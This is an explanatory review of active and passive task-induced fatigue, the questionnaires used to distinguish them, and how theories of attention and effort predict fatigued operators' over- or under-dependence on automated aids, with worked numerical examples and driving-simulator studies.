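# Active and passive fatigue and over-dependence on automation

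## Two kinds of fatigue and how dependence on automation is measured

Active fatigue and passive fatigue are two forms of task-induced fatigue, which comes from doing a task for a long time rather than from lack of sleep. Active fatigue follows prolonged high demand, when a person has to keep responding and adjusting. Passive fatigue follows monotony, typically a long spell of monitoring a system that rarely needs any action. Both matter to human factors, the branch of applied psychology that deals with people working with machines, because automation changes which kind of fatigue a worker is likely to have. A tired worker may also start to rely too heavily on an automated aid, which researchers call over-dependence. An automated aid is a system that recommends a decision or carries out part of a task under a person's supervision.

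Suppose two operators classify vehicles in drone images using the same aid, which marks each vehicle as hostile or friendly. The operator confirms the mark or overrides it. The first operator has spent two hours with more images than she can handle, plus radio calls, warning lights and route changes. The second has spent two hours at a screen where an image appears every few minutes and little else happens. Now the aid marks a friendly vehicle as hostile. Which operator is more likely to confirm the mistake? The first might confirm it because she has no time to look closely, the second because his mind has drifted. Either may also have stopped paying attention to the aid by this point.

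People who check things for a living can have either kind of fatigue. One pharmacist quoted in *Subjective Perceptions of Occupational Fatigue in Community Pharmacists* preferred steadily busy days because on slow ones it was hard to stay engaged and to "check back in" when a customer suddenly appeared. Others described working on "autopilot", which they noticed when their focus came back or when they could not remember a prescription they had just verified. Some of those episodes happened on days that were not slow, so the number of customers doesn't reliably show which kind of fatigue a pharmacist has.

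### The definitions

Paula Desmond and Peter Hancock distinguished active from passive fatigue in their 2001 chapter *Active and passive fatigue states*. *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, 2013) quotes their definitions. Active fatigue is the change of state that results from "continuous and prolonged, task-related psychomotor adjustment". Passive fatigue develops during "system monitoring with either rare or even no overt perceptual-motor requirements". Desmond and Hancock placed passive fatigue close to vigilance, the sustained watch for rare signals, and described it as building up over hours of "doing what appears to be nothing at all".

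Desmond and Hancock had driving in mind. *Fatigue States are Multidimensional* (Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, 2007) estimates that a driver on an interstate highway changes acceleration more than 1,000 times an hour and makes about as many steering corrections. Hours of these adjustments produce active fatigue, which Desmond and Hancock took to be the usual kind on the road. A trucker using cruise control on a straight, empty highway is closer to passive fatigue. Desmond and Hancock's main practical claim was that drivers' fatigue would change from active to passive as automation took over steering and speed.

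Both definitions identify a kind of fatigue by its cause, which is how much the hands, feet and eyes have to do. Later researchers widened the definitions. Saxby and colleagues (2013) associate active fatigue with cognitive overload, and passive fatigue with underload and monotony. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, attribute active fatigue to mental load and time on task, and passive fatigue to low arousal. Only the wider definitions let us call the overloaded image analyst actively fatigued, since she makes few movements that resemble steering.

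A second ambiguity is that "active fatigue" can mean either the demanding task an experimenter sets or the state the task is supposed to cause. Saxby and colleagues acknowledge that they use it for both. This is usually harmless, but a demanding task does not always fatigue participants, particularly in a short session, so showing that the task was hard does not show that anyone was tired. Active and passive fatigue also share a core of tiredness and aversion to effort, so a single question about how tired people feel will not distinguish them.

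### Sleepiness, boredom and workload

People say they are "tired" both when they want to sleep and when they want to stop working. The European Commission's *Fatigue* (2015) defines sleepiness as the neurobiological need to sleep, which arises from the body's wake and sleep drives. Fatigue has been linked from the beginning with labour, or in modern terms with performing a task. According to the review, sleepiness and fatigue lower mental and physical performance in much the same way, so an observer can't tell from errors alone which one a person has.

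Sleepiness and fatigue are better distinguished by what relieves them. Sleepiness typically needs sleep, whereas fatigue needs rest, with or without sleep. Reeve, Sheaves and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of the tiredness identification index*, tried to build a short questionnaire on that difference. Using answers from more than 6,700 adults in the United Kingdom, they reduced 40 items to eight that measure sleepiness and fatigue separately. Higher sleepiness was associated with shorter sleep, and higher fatigue with insomnia. A model that added a general factor of tiredness fitted slightly better than one with the two factors alone, so the two overlap. The fatigue measured is also broader than task-induced fatigue, because respondents rated a whole week.

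*Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction* (Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues, 2026) reports the same separation, with one exception. Forty people, mostly firefighters, police officers and soldiers, did easy and hard versions of several computer tasks. In a second study, 27 people did the tasks before bedtime and again after about two hours of sleep. One task was the N-back, in which participants judge whether each digit matches the one shown a set number of steps earlier. On a scale from 0 to 1, rated workload on the N-back rose from 0.33 in the easy version to 0.72 in the hard version, while drowsiness fell from 0.44 to 0.19. Short sleep raised drowsiness on the N-back from 0.30 to 0.43 but did not raise workload.

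With drowsiness figures of 0.44 and 0.43, people whose sleep had not been cut short, doing an easy and presumably dull task, and people woken after two hours rated themselves about equally drowsy. The samples and the task difficulty differed, so the match may be partly luck. Still, a high sleepiness rating evidently doesn't prove sleep loss, since monotony can also produce one. The experiment is less informative about fatigue itself, because Rivas-Vidal and colleagues computed their fatigue score from six workload ratings and three sleepiness ratings, so a harder task raises the score partly by raising the workload ratings.

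Boredom is harder to distinguish from passive fatigue. Chong and Baldwin describe a family of theories in which monitoring tasks bore people because they are monotonous and rarely call for a response, and bored people let their minds wander to find some stimulation. That is close to a description of passive fatigue. Saxby and colleagues (2007) pooled the answers of 288 simulator drivers to a new fatigue questionnaire and found seven factors, including separate ones for boredom and tiredness. But boredom after the drive correlated at −.68 with task engagement, the state of energy, motivation and concentration whose loss is the main sign of passive fatigue. Saxby and colleagues conceded that the boredom scale might be redundant. The remaining difference is mostly in timing, since a person can be bored in the first minute of a watch, while passive fatigue, on Desmond and Hancock's account, takes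 a long spell of monitoring to develop.

Momentary workload is the demand a person experiences while doing a task. It can be high before fatigue sets in. Someone five minutes into a frantic shift has a heavy workload but may still feel fresh. An earlier version of the standard workload questionnaire had nine scales, including one for fatigue. According to the NASA manual, its developers dropped the fatigue scale because they found it irrelevant to workload.

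### The two questionnaires

Researchers mostly use the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire to tell which kind of fatigue they have produced. Matthews, Campbell and colleagues (2002), in *Fundamental dimensions of subjective state in performance settings*, analysed statistically which of its scales rise and fall together, and found three broad dimensions: task engagement, distress and worry. Engagement covers energy, motivation and concentration. Distress covers tension, unpleasant mood and low confidence. Worry covers self-consciousness, low self-esteem and intruding thoughts about the task or private matters. Matthews, Szalma and colleagues (2013), in *Profiling Task Stress With The Dundee State Questionnaire*, count eleven narrower factors within these three dimensions.

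Matthews lists example items in his slides *Task-Induced Fatigue, Operator Engagement and the Control of Attention*. "Vigorous" is an item for energy and "nervous" for tension, while agreeing that "my mind is wandering a great deal" lowers the concentration score. He also reports correlations between the same people's scores six months apart, which range from zero to .46 on the nine scales with such figures. Correlations this low would be a failure for a personality test, but they are roughly what one wants here because the questionnaire is meant to measure a passing state.

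Participants fill in the questionnaire before and after the task, and the researcher analyzes the change in their scores. Scores are standardized against a large reference sample, so a change of −1 in engagement is a drop of one standard deviation. Saxby and colleagues (2013) expected both kinds of fatigue to lower engagement, with passive fatigue lowering it more, and expected active fatigue to raise distress. Their simulator experiments largely confirmed this. Worry is not specifically linked to either kind. Low engagement alone therefore does not identify passive fatigue, and the researcher also has to consider the distress score and what the person was doing.

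The full questionnaire has 96 items, and stopping a dull watch to hand it out would break the monotony the experiment is meant to study. Experimenters therefore usually collect ratings only once, at the end, and cannot tell exactly when during the session the state changed. Saxby and colleagues addressed this by giving separate groups drives of different lengths, which requires many more participants.

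The second instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or TLX, which NASA credits to Sandra Hart of its Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People rate six aspects of a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), an experiment on robots that help people with dementia take their medicines, used typical wording. Its participants rated, for instance, how "hurried or rushed" the pace was and how hard they had to work.

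In the original procedure each person also went through all 15 possible pairs of the six aspects and picked, from each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a person picks an aspect, from 0 to 5, is its weight, and the weights always add up to 15. The overall score is then

weighted TLX = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15.

Suppose a person monitoring a quiet system gives ratings, out of 100, of 60 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 20 for time pressure, 30 for performance (scored so that a poor result counts as load), 50 for effort and 40 for frustration. With respective weights of 5, 0, 1, 3, 4 and 2, the weighted score is 690 ÷ 15 = 46, while the plain average is 35. Most researchers now use the plain average, known as Raw TLX, because weighting takes time and has little demonstrable benefit, as *Synthetic TLX* (2026) notes. The same person's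 score depends on both the version and the rating scale, so a TLX score is hard to interpret without knowing how it was computed. Saxby and colleagues, for example, reported workload out of 60 in 2007 and out of 10 in 2013, from the same participants.

The TLX can help tell the two kinds of fatigue apart, though it assesses the demands of the task more than the state of the person. A high score with raised distress fits active fatigue, while a low score with a steep fall in engagement fits passive fatigue. This rule is imperfect because some theorists hold that keeping watch is itself hard mental work, in which case monitoring a screen where little happens can also produce a high score.

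### Words for depending too much or too little

Dependence, which many researchers call reliance, is how much a person uses or follows an automated aid. It is a behaviour, so it differs from trust, which is an attitude. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) point out in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that a person under pressure from other work may stop monitoring an aid even when their trust in it is low.

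An aid's reliability, the share of cases in which it is right, determines how much dependence on it is too much. Over-dependence, or misuse, means following the aid more than its accuracy warrants, while under-dependence, or disuse, means ignoring or overriding it more than its accuracy warrants. The same person can do both in a single session by accepting the aid's mistakes and rejecting its good advice, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale, though people often write as if they were.

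Complacency is checking an automated system too little. Merritt and colleagues find broad agreement on three conditions: a person is monitoring an automated system, they monitor it less often than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result. The last condition is contested because it makes a supposed effect of complacency part of its definition. An operator who never looked at the display would not count as complacent if nothing happened to go wrong. Some researchers therefore compare how often people check with how often they ideally should. This avoids the circularity, but the ideal rate is hard to work out, because constantly checking a very reliable aid takes attention away from other tasks that need it.

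Automation bias is using an aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. A complacent operator fails to check the system, whereas a biased operator may look at everything on the screen and still defer to the recommendation. In practice, both often lead to commission errors, in which the operator follows a wrong recommendation. The other common mistake is an omission error, in which the operator fails to act on a real problem, for example because the aid gave no warning.

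### Four ways to measure dependence

The most common measure of dependence is the share of the aid's recommendations a person accepts. It is easy to collect because the computer logs every click, and it uses every trial. But a person can accept a recommendation without depending on it. An analyst who studies each image, reaches her own conclusion and then confirms the aid's matching answer gets the same score as one who confirms without looking. If the experiment includes a condition without the aid, comparing answers across the two conditions helps tell these cases apart.

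The rate also depends on what counts as a trial. In the drone studies in his slides, Matthews defines reliance as the percentage of responses that follow the automation, and counts ignored images separately, as neglect. For example, if an overloaded operator responds to 48 of 60 images and follows the aid on 42, her reliance is 87.5%, though she followed only 70% of the aid's recommendations. The effect of ignoring an image also depends on the level of automation, meaning how much of the task the aid does. An ignored image leads to no action if the aid waits for consent, but if the aid acts unless someone stops it, ignoring the image has the same effect as accepting the recommendation, so a neglectful operator looks like a dependent one.

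The second measure is the rate of commission errors, which is how often operators accept wrong recommendations. It is the most directly relevant measure to the question about the two drone operators. Researchers can use it only when they know the right answer, which is easy in a laboratory and often impossible at work. It also rests on few observations, because a good aid is rarely wrong. Adding mistakes would provide more data but make the aid less reliable, and people treat an unreliable aid differently. Researchers also can't tell from a commission error alone why it happened. The operator may not have looked, or may have looked carefully at a blurry vehicle and misjudged it without relying on the aid.

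Researchers can also measure checking directly, by recording how often a person opens the raw data behind a recommendation or how long they look at the relevant part of the display. Merritt and colleagues cite eye-tracking work in which operators who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the area that showed the automated process. These measures can detect complacency before it causes harm. But people can look at a display without paying attention to it, and two teams that moved the automated task to the centre of the screen did not eliminate complacency. This is a serious limitation for studies of passive fatigue, where attention is expected to wander. Some researchers instead ask people how often they would check. Merritt and colleagues did this with 475 online respondents, and attitudes to monitoring predicted the answers moderately well (a correlation of −.42 with complacency).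 They describe this as preliminary evidence, since what people say about imaginary situations may not match what they do at the end of a shift.

Finally, an experimenter can let people choose whether to switch the automation on. Matthews describes a simulator study in which 44 drivers used the automation and 49 did not. This measure suits cars, where drivers make that choice every day, but it involves a different decision from the other measures. A driver who turns on automatic steering may still watch the road closely, and an exhausted driver may be sensible to turn it on. The choice also affects fatigue, because a driver who hands over the controls takes on the kind of monitoring that produces passive fatigue.

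### An illustration with sixty decisions

An invented example illustrates the difference between the first two measures. Three operators each make 60 decisions with two possible answers, such as hostile or friendly, using an aid that is right on 52 and wrong on 8, a reliability of 86.7%. Because there are only two answers, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the correct answer, and overriding a right one always gives an error.

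| Operator | Right recommendations accepted (of 52) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 8) | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 52 | 0 | 86.7% | 60 |
| Y | 45 | 7 | 86.7% | 46 |
| Z | 40 | 7 | 78.3% | 41 |

Operator X accepts all the good recommendations and overrides all the bad ones. Operator Y has the same acceptance rate, which equals the aid's reliability, so Y's reliance on the aid looks perfectly calibrated by this measure. But Y makes only 46 correct decisions, accepting 45 good recommendations and overriding one bad one. Y accepts 87% of the good recommendations and 88% of the bad ones, about what we would expect from someone who accepts seven in eight without looking at the image.

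Y would have done better to accept everything, which would have let all 8 mistakes through but still produced 52 correct decisions. So a high rate of commission errors does not by itself prove that a person is using the aid foolishly. If the images are so hard that the operator can't tell when the aid is wrong, following it every time is the best policy available. Operators can fairly be called over-dependent only when a closer look would have caught the mistake.

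A little algebra shows why the acceptance rate hides so much. Call the aid's reliability r, the share of right recommendations that a person accepts a, and the share of wrong ones b. Then

acceptance rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

share of correct decisions = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b).

When r is 86.7%, wrong recommendations have a weight of only 13.3% in the acceptance rate. If an operator went from catching all of the aid's mistakes to catching none, the acceptance rate would rise by at most 13.3 percentage points. A modest change in how often the same operator accepts correct recommendations could cancel that rise. The more accurate the aid, the less its acceptance rate reflects what people do when it fails. The direct measure, b, is imprecise here because there are only eight wrong recommendations, so one click changes it by 12.5 points. Researchers therefore need many participants before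 they can trust a difference.

Now suppose that Y and Z are the same person, at the start of a shift and two hours later. The operator still accepts seven of the eight wrong recommendations, so over-dependence has not fallen. But the operator now rejects 12 good recommendations, up from 7, and so makes five fewer correct decisions. This growing under-dependence lowers the acceptance rate from 86.7% to 78.3%. Someone with only that figure might report that fatigue had made the operator less dependent on the aid, because the acceptance rate doesn't separate good recommendations from wrong ones.

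## What theories of attention and effort predict

Most theories of attention and effort imply that tired people will depend more on an automated aid, because checking its recommendations takes effort and tired people tend to put in less. The theories differ on why tired people do less. *Fatigue, automation and autonomy*, a review chapter on driving and drone operation, concludes that two mechanisms may be common among people who supervise automation, who run low on the mental resources that attention requires and also regulate how much effort they spend. An operator who can't check the aid properly needs a break or an easier display, whereas one who no longer wants to check it may start again if the stakes go up.

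Few of the theorists had advice-giving aids in mind, so most predictions about dependence are inferences from more general claims about attention or effort.

### Running short of attention

Resource theory treats attention as a limited supply that mental work uses up. It explains the vigilance decrement, in which reactions slow or errors increase as time passes on a tedious monitoring task (Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues, 2008). In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argue that watching for rare signals is hard mental work and that doing it without a break drains resources. Difficult detection tasks need nearly all of a person's resources, so performance falls as resources do. An older view holds that monitoring is undemanding and that performance declines because understimulation lowers arousal. Helton and Russell (2015) specify that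 resource theory concerns resources for executive processing, the kind of thinking that directs attention, rather than willpower in general.

Of the two drone operators, one is overloaded with images and radio calls, and the other watches a screen that is almost always quiet. Telling a hostile vehicle from a friendly one takes a close look. If the overloaded operator's resources are low, she may look at the image and still miss the detail that shows the aid is wrong, so her commission errors rise. The other operator's commission errors should rise too, but only if his watch has been demanding enough to deplete his resources.

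Checking the information poorly can also lead an operator to override a correct recommendation, so resource theory doesn't necessarily predict that fatigue raises the acceptance rate. The effect depends on what tired people do when they are unsure. Someone who realises that her judgement has got worse has good reason to defer to the aid more often.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually considered separately, and proposed that both result from where people direct their attention. Complacency occurs when an operator has several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for her attention. Because a reliable aid rarely needs correcting, she attends to the tasks that will fail without her, which works well until the aid makes a mistake. In automation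 bias, the operator similarly looks less hard for evidence that might contradict the aid's recommendation.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an early experiment that supports this account. Non-pilots worked on a flight simulation that involved tracking, managing fuel and monitoring a system for failures. When they did the monitoring by hand, they detected more than 70% of the failures. When automation did the monitoring and they still had the other two tasks, they detected far fewer. Detection did not drop among people who only had to supervise the automation.

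The attentional account therefore predicts more dependence on automation in active fatigue, at least while the overload lasts, and especially when the aid is reliable. But the experiment varied momentary workload rather than fatigue, and the account makes no strong prediction about how dependence changes over hours of work. It also gives little reason to expect complacency in passive fatigue, because an operator with little to do has no other task to attend to.

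An operator's own thoughts might take the place of a competing task. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacent operators turn their spare attention to matters unrelated to the task. They cite a simulator study in which pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation, when they were not interacting with the system. If daydreams compete for attention as fuel management does, passive fatigue should increase dependence as well. Gouraud and colleagues leave open whether complacency leads to mind wandering or the other way round.

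### Deciding how much effort to spend

In the psychologist Robert Hockey's compensatory control model, a person compares current performance with a goal and adjusts effort to close the gap. Earle, Hockey and colleagues, in *Separating the effects of task load and task motivation*, describe this in terms of an effort budget. Effort rises with demand until it reaches the budget's limit, which the person can then raise, keep or lower. Hockey saw fatigue as a push to withdraw from unrewarding goals so that people can turn to others, and he rejected the idea that it is a drained supply. This view would help explain why, as he argues in his 2013 book, meaningful or self-initiated work is rarely tiring.

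Raising the limit on effort leads to what Hockey calls strain, which Szalma and Teo (2012), in *Spatial and temporal task characteristics as stress*, summarise as "effort with distress", because the person tries to maintain performance but feels worse. The person can instead settle for a lower goal and disengage, with little effort and little distress.

Earle and colleagues tested whether demand or effort causes fatigue. In three sessions, 28 people ran a spacecraft's simulated life-support system for 100 minutes, taking manual control when one, three or five of its automatic controllers failed. One group received standard instructions, while the other was told that critical experiments on board depended on very stable conditions and that the mission needed their maximum effort. The extra motivation did not change how demanding people found the task or how anxious it made them. But it increased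 their effort, and their fatigue rose more steeply with the number of failures.

Afterwards, all participants looked for faults in a network. They could reason out where a fault must be or, with less effort, test points almost at random. The more motivated group used low-effort strategies more. The sample was small, and participants rated their own effort and fatigue. Still, this after-effect would matter to someone using an automated aid, because accepting a recommendation unchecked is often the lowest-effort strategy.

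Hockey's model and resource theory make different predictions about easy tasks. Resource theory predicts that a depleted person will do worst where the work is hardest. Saxby and colleagues describe an earlier simulator experiment by Matthews and Desmond in which fatigued drivers steered less accurately on straight stretches but not on curves. The drivers may have underestimated the demands of the straight stretches and relaxed too much, while making up for their fatigue on the curves. This result fits Hockey's account of how people regulate effort better than it fits depletion.

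Hockey's model predicts that an actively fatigued operator in a state of strain will keep checking the aid, so her dependence on it will hardly change, although she may neglect less important tasks. If she considers checking one of those tasks, she will stop doing it and accept more mistakes. A passively fatigued operator is more likely to have disengaged. He lowers his standard from catching every mistake to keeping up with the images, and accepts the aid's recommendations if that is the easiest way to keep up.

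If effort causes fatigue, someone who makes little effort during a quiet watch shouldn't become fatigued in Hockey's sense. "Passive fatigue" would then be another name for disengagement, unless staying alert at a quiet screen takes more effort than it seems.

### Too little demand

Hancock and Warm, in *A dynamic model of stress and sustained attention* (1989), treated the task itself as a primary source of stress. In their model, people adapt successfully across a wide middle range of demand, but adaptation fails as demand becomes far too low or far too high. Szalma and Teo explain that comfort declines first, then performance and, in extreme conditions, the body's own regulation. An operator may therefore feel stressed or overworked well before she makes more mistakes. Hancock and Warm thought these transitions might be abrupt, whereas Hockey expected performance to degrade gradually.

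The model predicts that both kinds of fatigue can make performance unstable, but not whether dependence on automation will rise or fall. Szalma and Teo match its regions to Hockey's modes. When demand exceeds a person's capacity, she may keep trying, in which case performance falls while workload rises, or give up, in which case both fall. An operator who has given up could accept all of the aid's recommendations or ignore them.

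The evidence is also better for overload than for underload. Szalma and Teo asked people to watch one, two, four or eight displays for pairs of digits that were identical or differed by one. Each condition had between 8 and 20 events a minute. As demand increased, workload and stress rose and accuracy fell, steeply at the highest levels of demand. The form of these changes did not entirely match the theory. Even the slowest condition had an event every seven or eight seconds, so the experiment could not show what happens when almost nothing occurs. Szalma and Teo acknowledged that direct evidence of stress from too little demand was lacking for complex mental tasks.

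In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton proposed that underload impairs performance because a person's maximum attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little attention. They call this malleable attentional resources theory. Applied research on attention usually assumes instead that the maximum stays the same from task to task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dealing with a failure takes 50 units of attention. A driver who is steering and controlling the speed has a capacity of 80 and can handle it. If the car is fully automated, the same driver's capacity may shrink to 30, which is too little.

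To measure capacity, Young and Stanton gave drivers a second task and divided the number of correct responses by the total time they spent looking at it. A driver who gives 30 correct answers in 60 seconds of looking scores 0.5, while one who needs 100 seconds scores 0.3. They found this ratio rose and fell with mental workload. But a driver with nothing else to do has no reason to hurry, and a slow response could reflect low effort as easily as low capacity. Young and Stanton consider it an advantage that their theory doesn't need effort or motivation, but this measure can't show that they are right to leave them out.

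The theory predicts that a drone operator with little to do will accept more of the aid's mistakes, because his attentional capacity has shrunk. He sees that the aid has marked a vehicle as hostile but lacks the attention to work out that the mark is wrong. An overloaded operator still has her full capacity, so her dependence on the aid should not increase until demand exceeds that capacity.

The timing of the change could help test this explanation. According to *Staying in Control* (Young, 2024), capacity typically declines within the first minute of low demand, and full re-engagement can take up to a minute. Passive fatigue, as Desmond and Hancock described it, builds up over hours. If shrinking capacity is the cause, an operator should start missing the aid's mistakes almost as soon as a quiet watch begins, and the rate of misses should then level off. If fatigue is the cause, the rate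 should keep rising. An experiment that only compares a quiet group with a busy one at the end of a session can't distinguish these explanations.

Young also distinguishes underload from over-trust. An underloaded operator may distrust the aid and still fail to notice its mistake.

### Is quiet monitoring really undemanding?

Young and Stanton's theory and the idea of passive fatigue both assume that monitoring an automated system can be undemanding, but research on vigilance casts doubt on this. Grier et al. (2003) note that vigilance tasks impose a substantial workload and can be highly stressful, which suggests that performance declines because resources run down rather than because arousal falls. Warm and colleagues reach the same conclusion from workload ratings, brain measurements and stress questionnaires. They report that vigilance tasks lower engagement but also raise distress, and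 that harder tasks do so more.

Raised distress usually indicates active fatigue. If watching a screen can also raise distress, an operator's hands may be idle, as Desmond and Hancock's definition of passive fatigue requires, while his mind is overloaded. We would then classify his fatigue as passive from his movements but active from his questionnaire answers.

Saxby and colleagues found a different pattern in a driving simulator. People in a fully automated car, who watched for a failure signal that never came, reported low workload and a large loss of engagement. People who had to correct for wind gusts reported high workload and distress. Warm and Matthews co-wrote both this study and the vigilance review, so the two sets of findings do not come from rival research groups.

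A more likely explanation is that the tasks differed. Many vigilance experiments are monotonous but demanding, because the observer has to make a difficult judgement every few seconds. A person in an automated car also has a monotonous task, but has very few judgements to make. Gouraud and colleagues add that theories that treat vigilance as demanding work do not explain why pilots' minds wandered more when automation left them little to do.

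Researchers therefore can't tell which kind of fatigue a job will produce just from knowing that it involves monitoring. The dispute matters less for dependence than for the remedy, because overload and underload can both lead an operator to miss the aid's mistakes. Reducing demand would help an operator whose work is too hard, but it could make things worse for one who has too little to do.

### When consulting the aid is work

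Using an aid can take effort, though predictions of greater dependence often assume that following it is the easy option. An operator may have to open a window, read a recommendation, compare it with the image and decide whether to trust it. Human factors researchers call the effort of deciding whether and how to use an aid cognitive overhead. A tired operator can avoid it by task-shedding, which means dropping parts of a job to save effort. If the operator stops consulting the aid, dependence falls.

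Both active and passive fatigue could lead operators to stop checking an automated aid. An overloaded operator may stop because she has more urgent things to do, and one with little to do may stop because he no longer cares to open another window. If the aid acts unless someone stops it, this task-shedding lets all its mistakes through.

*Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026) provides some evidence that checking an aid is tiring. Its 310 participants reported mental strain from processing AI output and repeatedly verifying it. People who are tired of verifying answers can either stop using the aid or stop verifying, and this finding does not show which they will do. The research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests that the choice depends on relative effort. Explanations of an AI system's output can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when verifying the output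 is easy compared with solving the task alone.

### An illustration with three options

A small cost model with invented numbers illustrates how fatigue could change dependence in either direction. Suppose that a wrong decision costs 10 units, and that a full check of an image costs 1 unit of effort and always gives the right answer. An operator who accepts the aid's recommendation without looking makes no effort but lets all its mistakes through. If the aid is right 86.7% of the time, the average cost is

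accepting unchecked = 13.3% × 10 = 1.33.

A rested operator should therefore check, since the effort of checking (1) is less than the expected loss from accepting unchecked (1.33). Fatigue makes checking feel more effortful. Once that effort rises above 1.33, accepting unchecked is the better choice, so dependence increases, as most of the theories predict. With an aid that is right only 60% of the time, the expected loss from accepting unchecked is 40% × 10 = 4, so checking would have to feel four times as effortful before the operator switched to accepting unchecked.

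Now suppose that the operator can also ignore the aid and judge the image at a glance. This costs 0.2 units of effort and gives the right answer 90% of the time, so

quick unaided judgement = 0.2 + 10% × 10 = 1.2.

That leads to a smaller overall loss than accepting the 86.7% reliable aid unchecked. Once a full check takes more than 1.2 units of effort, the operator does best to ignore the aid, and dependence falls. Fatigue presumably makes a quick judgement take more effort too. If fatigue multiplies the effort of a full check and a quick judgement by the same factor but leaves accuracy unchanged, the results are as follows.

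| Effort costs | Full check | Quick unaided judgement | Accept unchecked | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested (×1) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.33 | Full check |
| Tired (×1.5) | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.33 | Quick unaided judgement |
| Very tired (×2) | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.33 | Accept unchecked |

Moderate fatigue lowers both dependence and the acceptance rate here, and severe fatigue raises both. An operator who checks fully accepts 86.7% of recommendations, all of them correct. One who judges at a glance agrees with the aid about 79% of the time, assuming two possible answers and operator errors unrelated to the aid's. The very tired operator accepts 100%. The share of wrong recommendations accepted rises from 0% to 10% and then to 100%. In the middle row, therefore, commission errors have increased even though the acceptance rate has fallen and the operator isn't using the aid at all.

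The result in the middle row is close. If fatigue also lowered the accuracy of a quick judgement from 90% to 89%, the cost of that judgement would be 1.40, and the tired operator would accept the aid's recommendation instead. If reading the recommendation took as much effort as a quick judgement, accepting it would never be the best option, however tired the operator became. Similarly, if the aid were only 60% reliable, even the very tired operator in the table would do better to ignore it.

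The theories imply different changes in these numbers. Depletion makes checks and quick judgements less accurate, while Hockey's kind of fatigue makes them feel more effortful. Competing tasks add the loss from whatever the operator neglects while she checks. If capacity has shrunk, a full check may not be possible. A disengaged operator may also care less about errors. Halving the loss from an error from 10 to 5 has the same effect on the choice as doubling the effort of every option, so an operator who cares less about errors behaves like one who is more tired.

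Real operators don't make these calculations, and they may not know how reliable the aid is. Parasuraman and Riley concluded in 1997 that trust, workload and risk can influence whether people use automation, but that large individual differences and interactions between such factors make its use hard to predict.

The table below lists the directions the theories predict. "More" means an operator accepts more of the aid's wrong recommendations, and "less" means the operator consults or follows the aid less often.

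| Theory | Active fatigue | Passive fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Resource theory | More, though the operator may also reject more good advice | More, if monitoring is demanding enough to drain resources |
| Attentional account of complacency and automation bias | More, especially with a reliable aid and competing tasks | No firm prediction; more if mind wandering competes for attention |
| Compensatory control: strain | Little change, unless the operator treats checking as a low priority | Little change, if the operator makes the effort to stay alert |
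| Compensatory control: disengagement | More, if accepting is the easiest option | More, if accepting is the easiest option |
| Dynamic model of stress | Unstable performance; direction not specified | Unstable performance; direction not specified |
| Malleable attentional resources | No increase until demand exceeds full capacity | More, from early in the watch |
| Task-shedding | Less, if consulting the aid is work | Less, if consulting the aid is work |

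## Driving and flight experiments that produce each kind of fatigue

To test whether either kind of fatigue changes how people use an aid, researchers have to produce the two kinds separately. Most have tried this in driving simulators, where they can easily give one person too much to do and another almost nothing.

*Fatigue and Automation-Induced Impairments in Simulated Driving Performance* (Desmond, Hancock and Monette, 1998) reports an early experiment in which the same people made a manual drive and an automated one. Three times in each drive, the car veered towards the edge of the road, pushed by a gust of wind in the manual drive and because the system failed in the automated one. After each failure, the driver had to steer until the system worked again. The car drifted in the same direction and by the same amount in both drives, so the researchers could compare how well people recovered.

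Drivers recovered better when they had been steering all along. Desmond and colleagues concluded that automation makes driving seem undemanding, so tired drivers put in too little effort. But drivers felt more tired after both the manual and the automated drives. A simpler explanation for the worse recovery after an automation failure is that drivers who had been watching had to notice the failure, take the wheel and get used to the feel of it, while those already steering only had to correct the car. Most later experiments also leave both explanations open.

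### Wind gusts and a car that drives itself

In their 2013 article, Saxby and colleagues turned Desmond and Hancock's definitions into driving conditions. Drivers in the active condition had to keep correcting their steering and speed against wind gusts. In the passive condition, the car controlled its own steering and speed, and the driver watched two red diamonds at the top of the screen. If one turned into a downward arrow, it would mean the automation had failed and the driver had to press the turn signal. No arrow ever appeared, but watching for one gave drivers a reason to stay awake. A control group drove normally, without gusts. All three groups had the same road, with oncoming traffic but no other vehicles in their lane, and the researchers varied the roadside scenery to limit boredom.

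In Study 1, 108 students drove for 10, 30 or 50 minutes, with 12 students in each combination of condition and length. They filled in the Dundee questionnaire before and after the drive. Afterwards they rated their workload and answered questions about how they had judged the task and coped with it. Workload was highest with the gusts and lowest with the automation, as planned. Across all students, engagement fell by 0.67 standard deviations and distress rose by 0.93. Engagement fell most in the passive group, and distress rose most in the active group.

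The active group's engagement fell during the drive, but less than that of the control group, who drove normally, and the active group finished more engaged. By this measure, the gusts seem to have distressed drivers but kept them from tiring. Saxby and colleagues themselves call the task "as much stressful as fatiguing". Distress also did not depend on how long people drove. If drivers are as distressed after 10 minutes as after 50, they are probably reacting to their current workload rather than to fatigue. The manipulation may therefore have produced stress more than active fatigue.

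The other questionnaires fit this interpretation. Compared with the control group, the active group found the drive more challenging, more threatening and harder to control. They focused more on the task but spent more effort on their own feelings too, for instance by blaming themselves for becoming too emotional. This pattern resembles the state Hockey calls strain.

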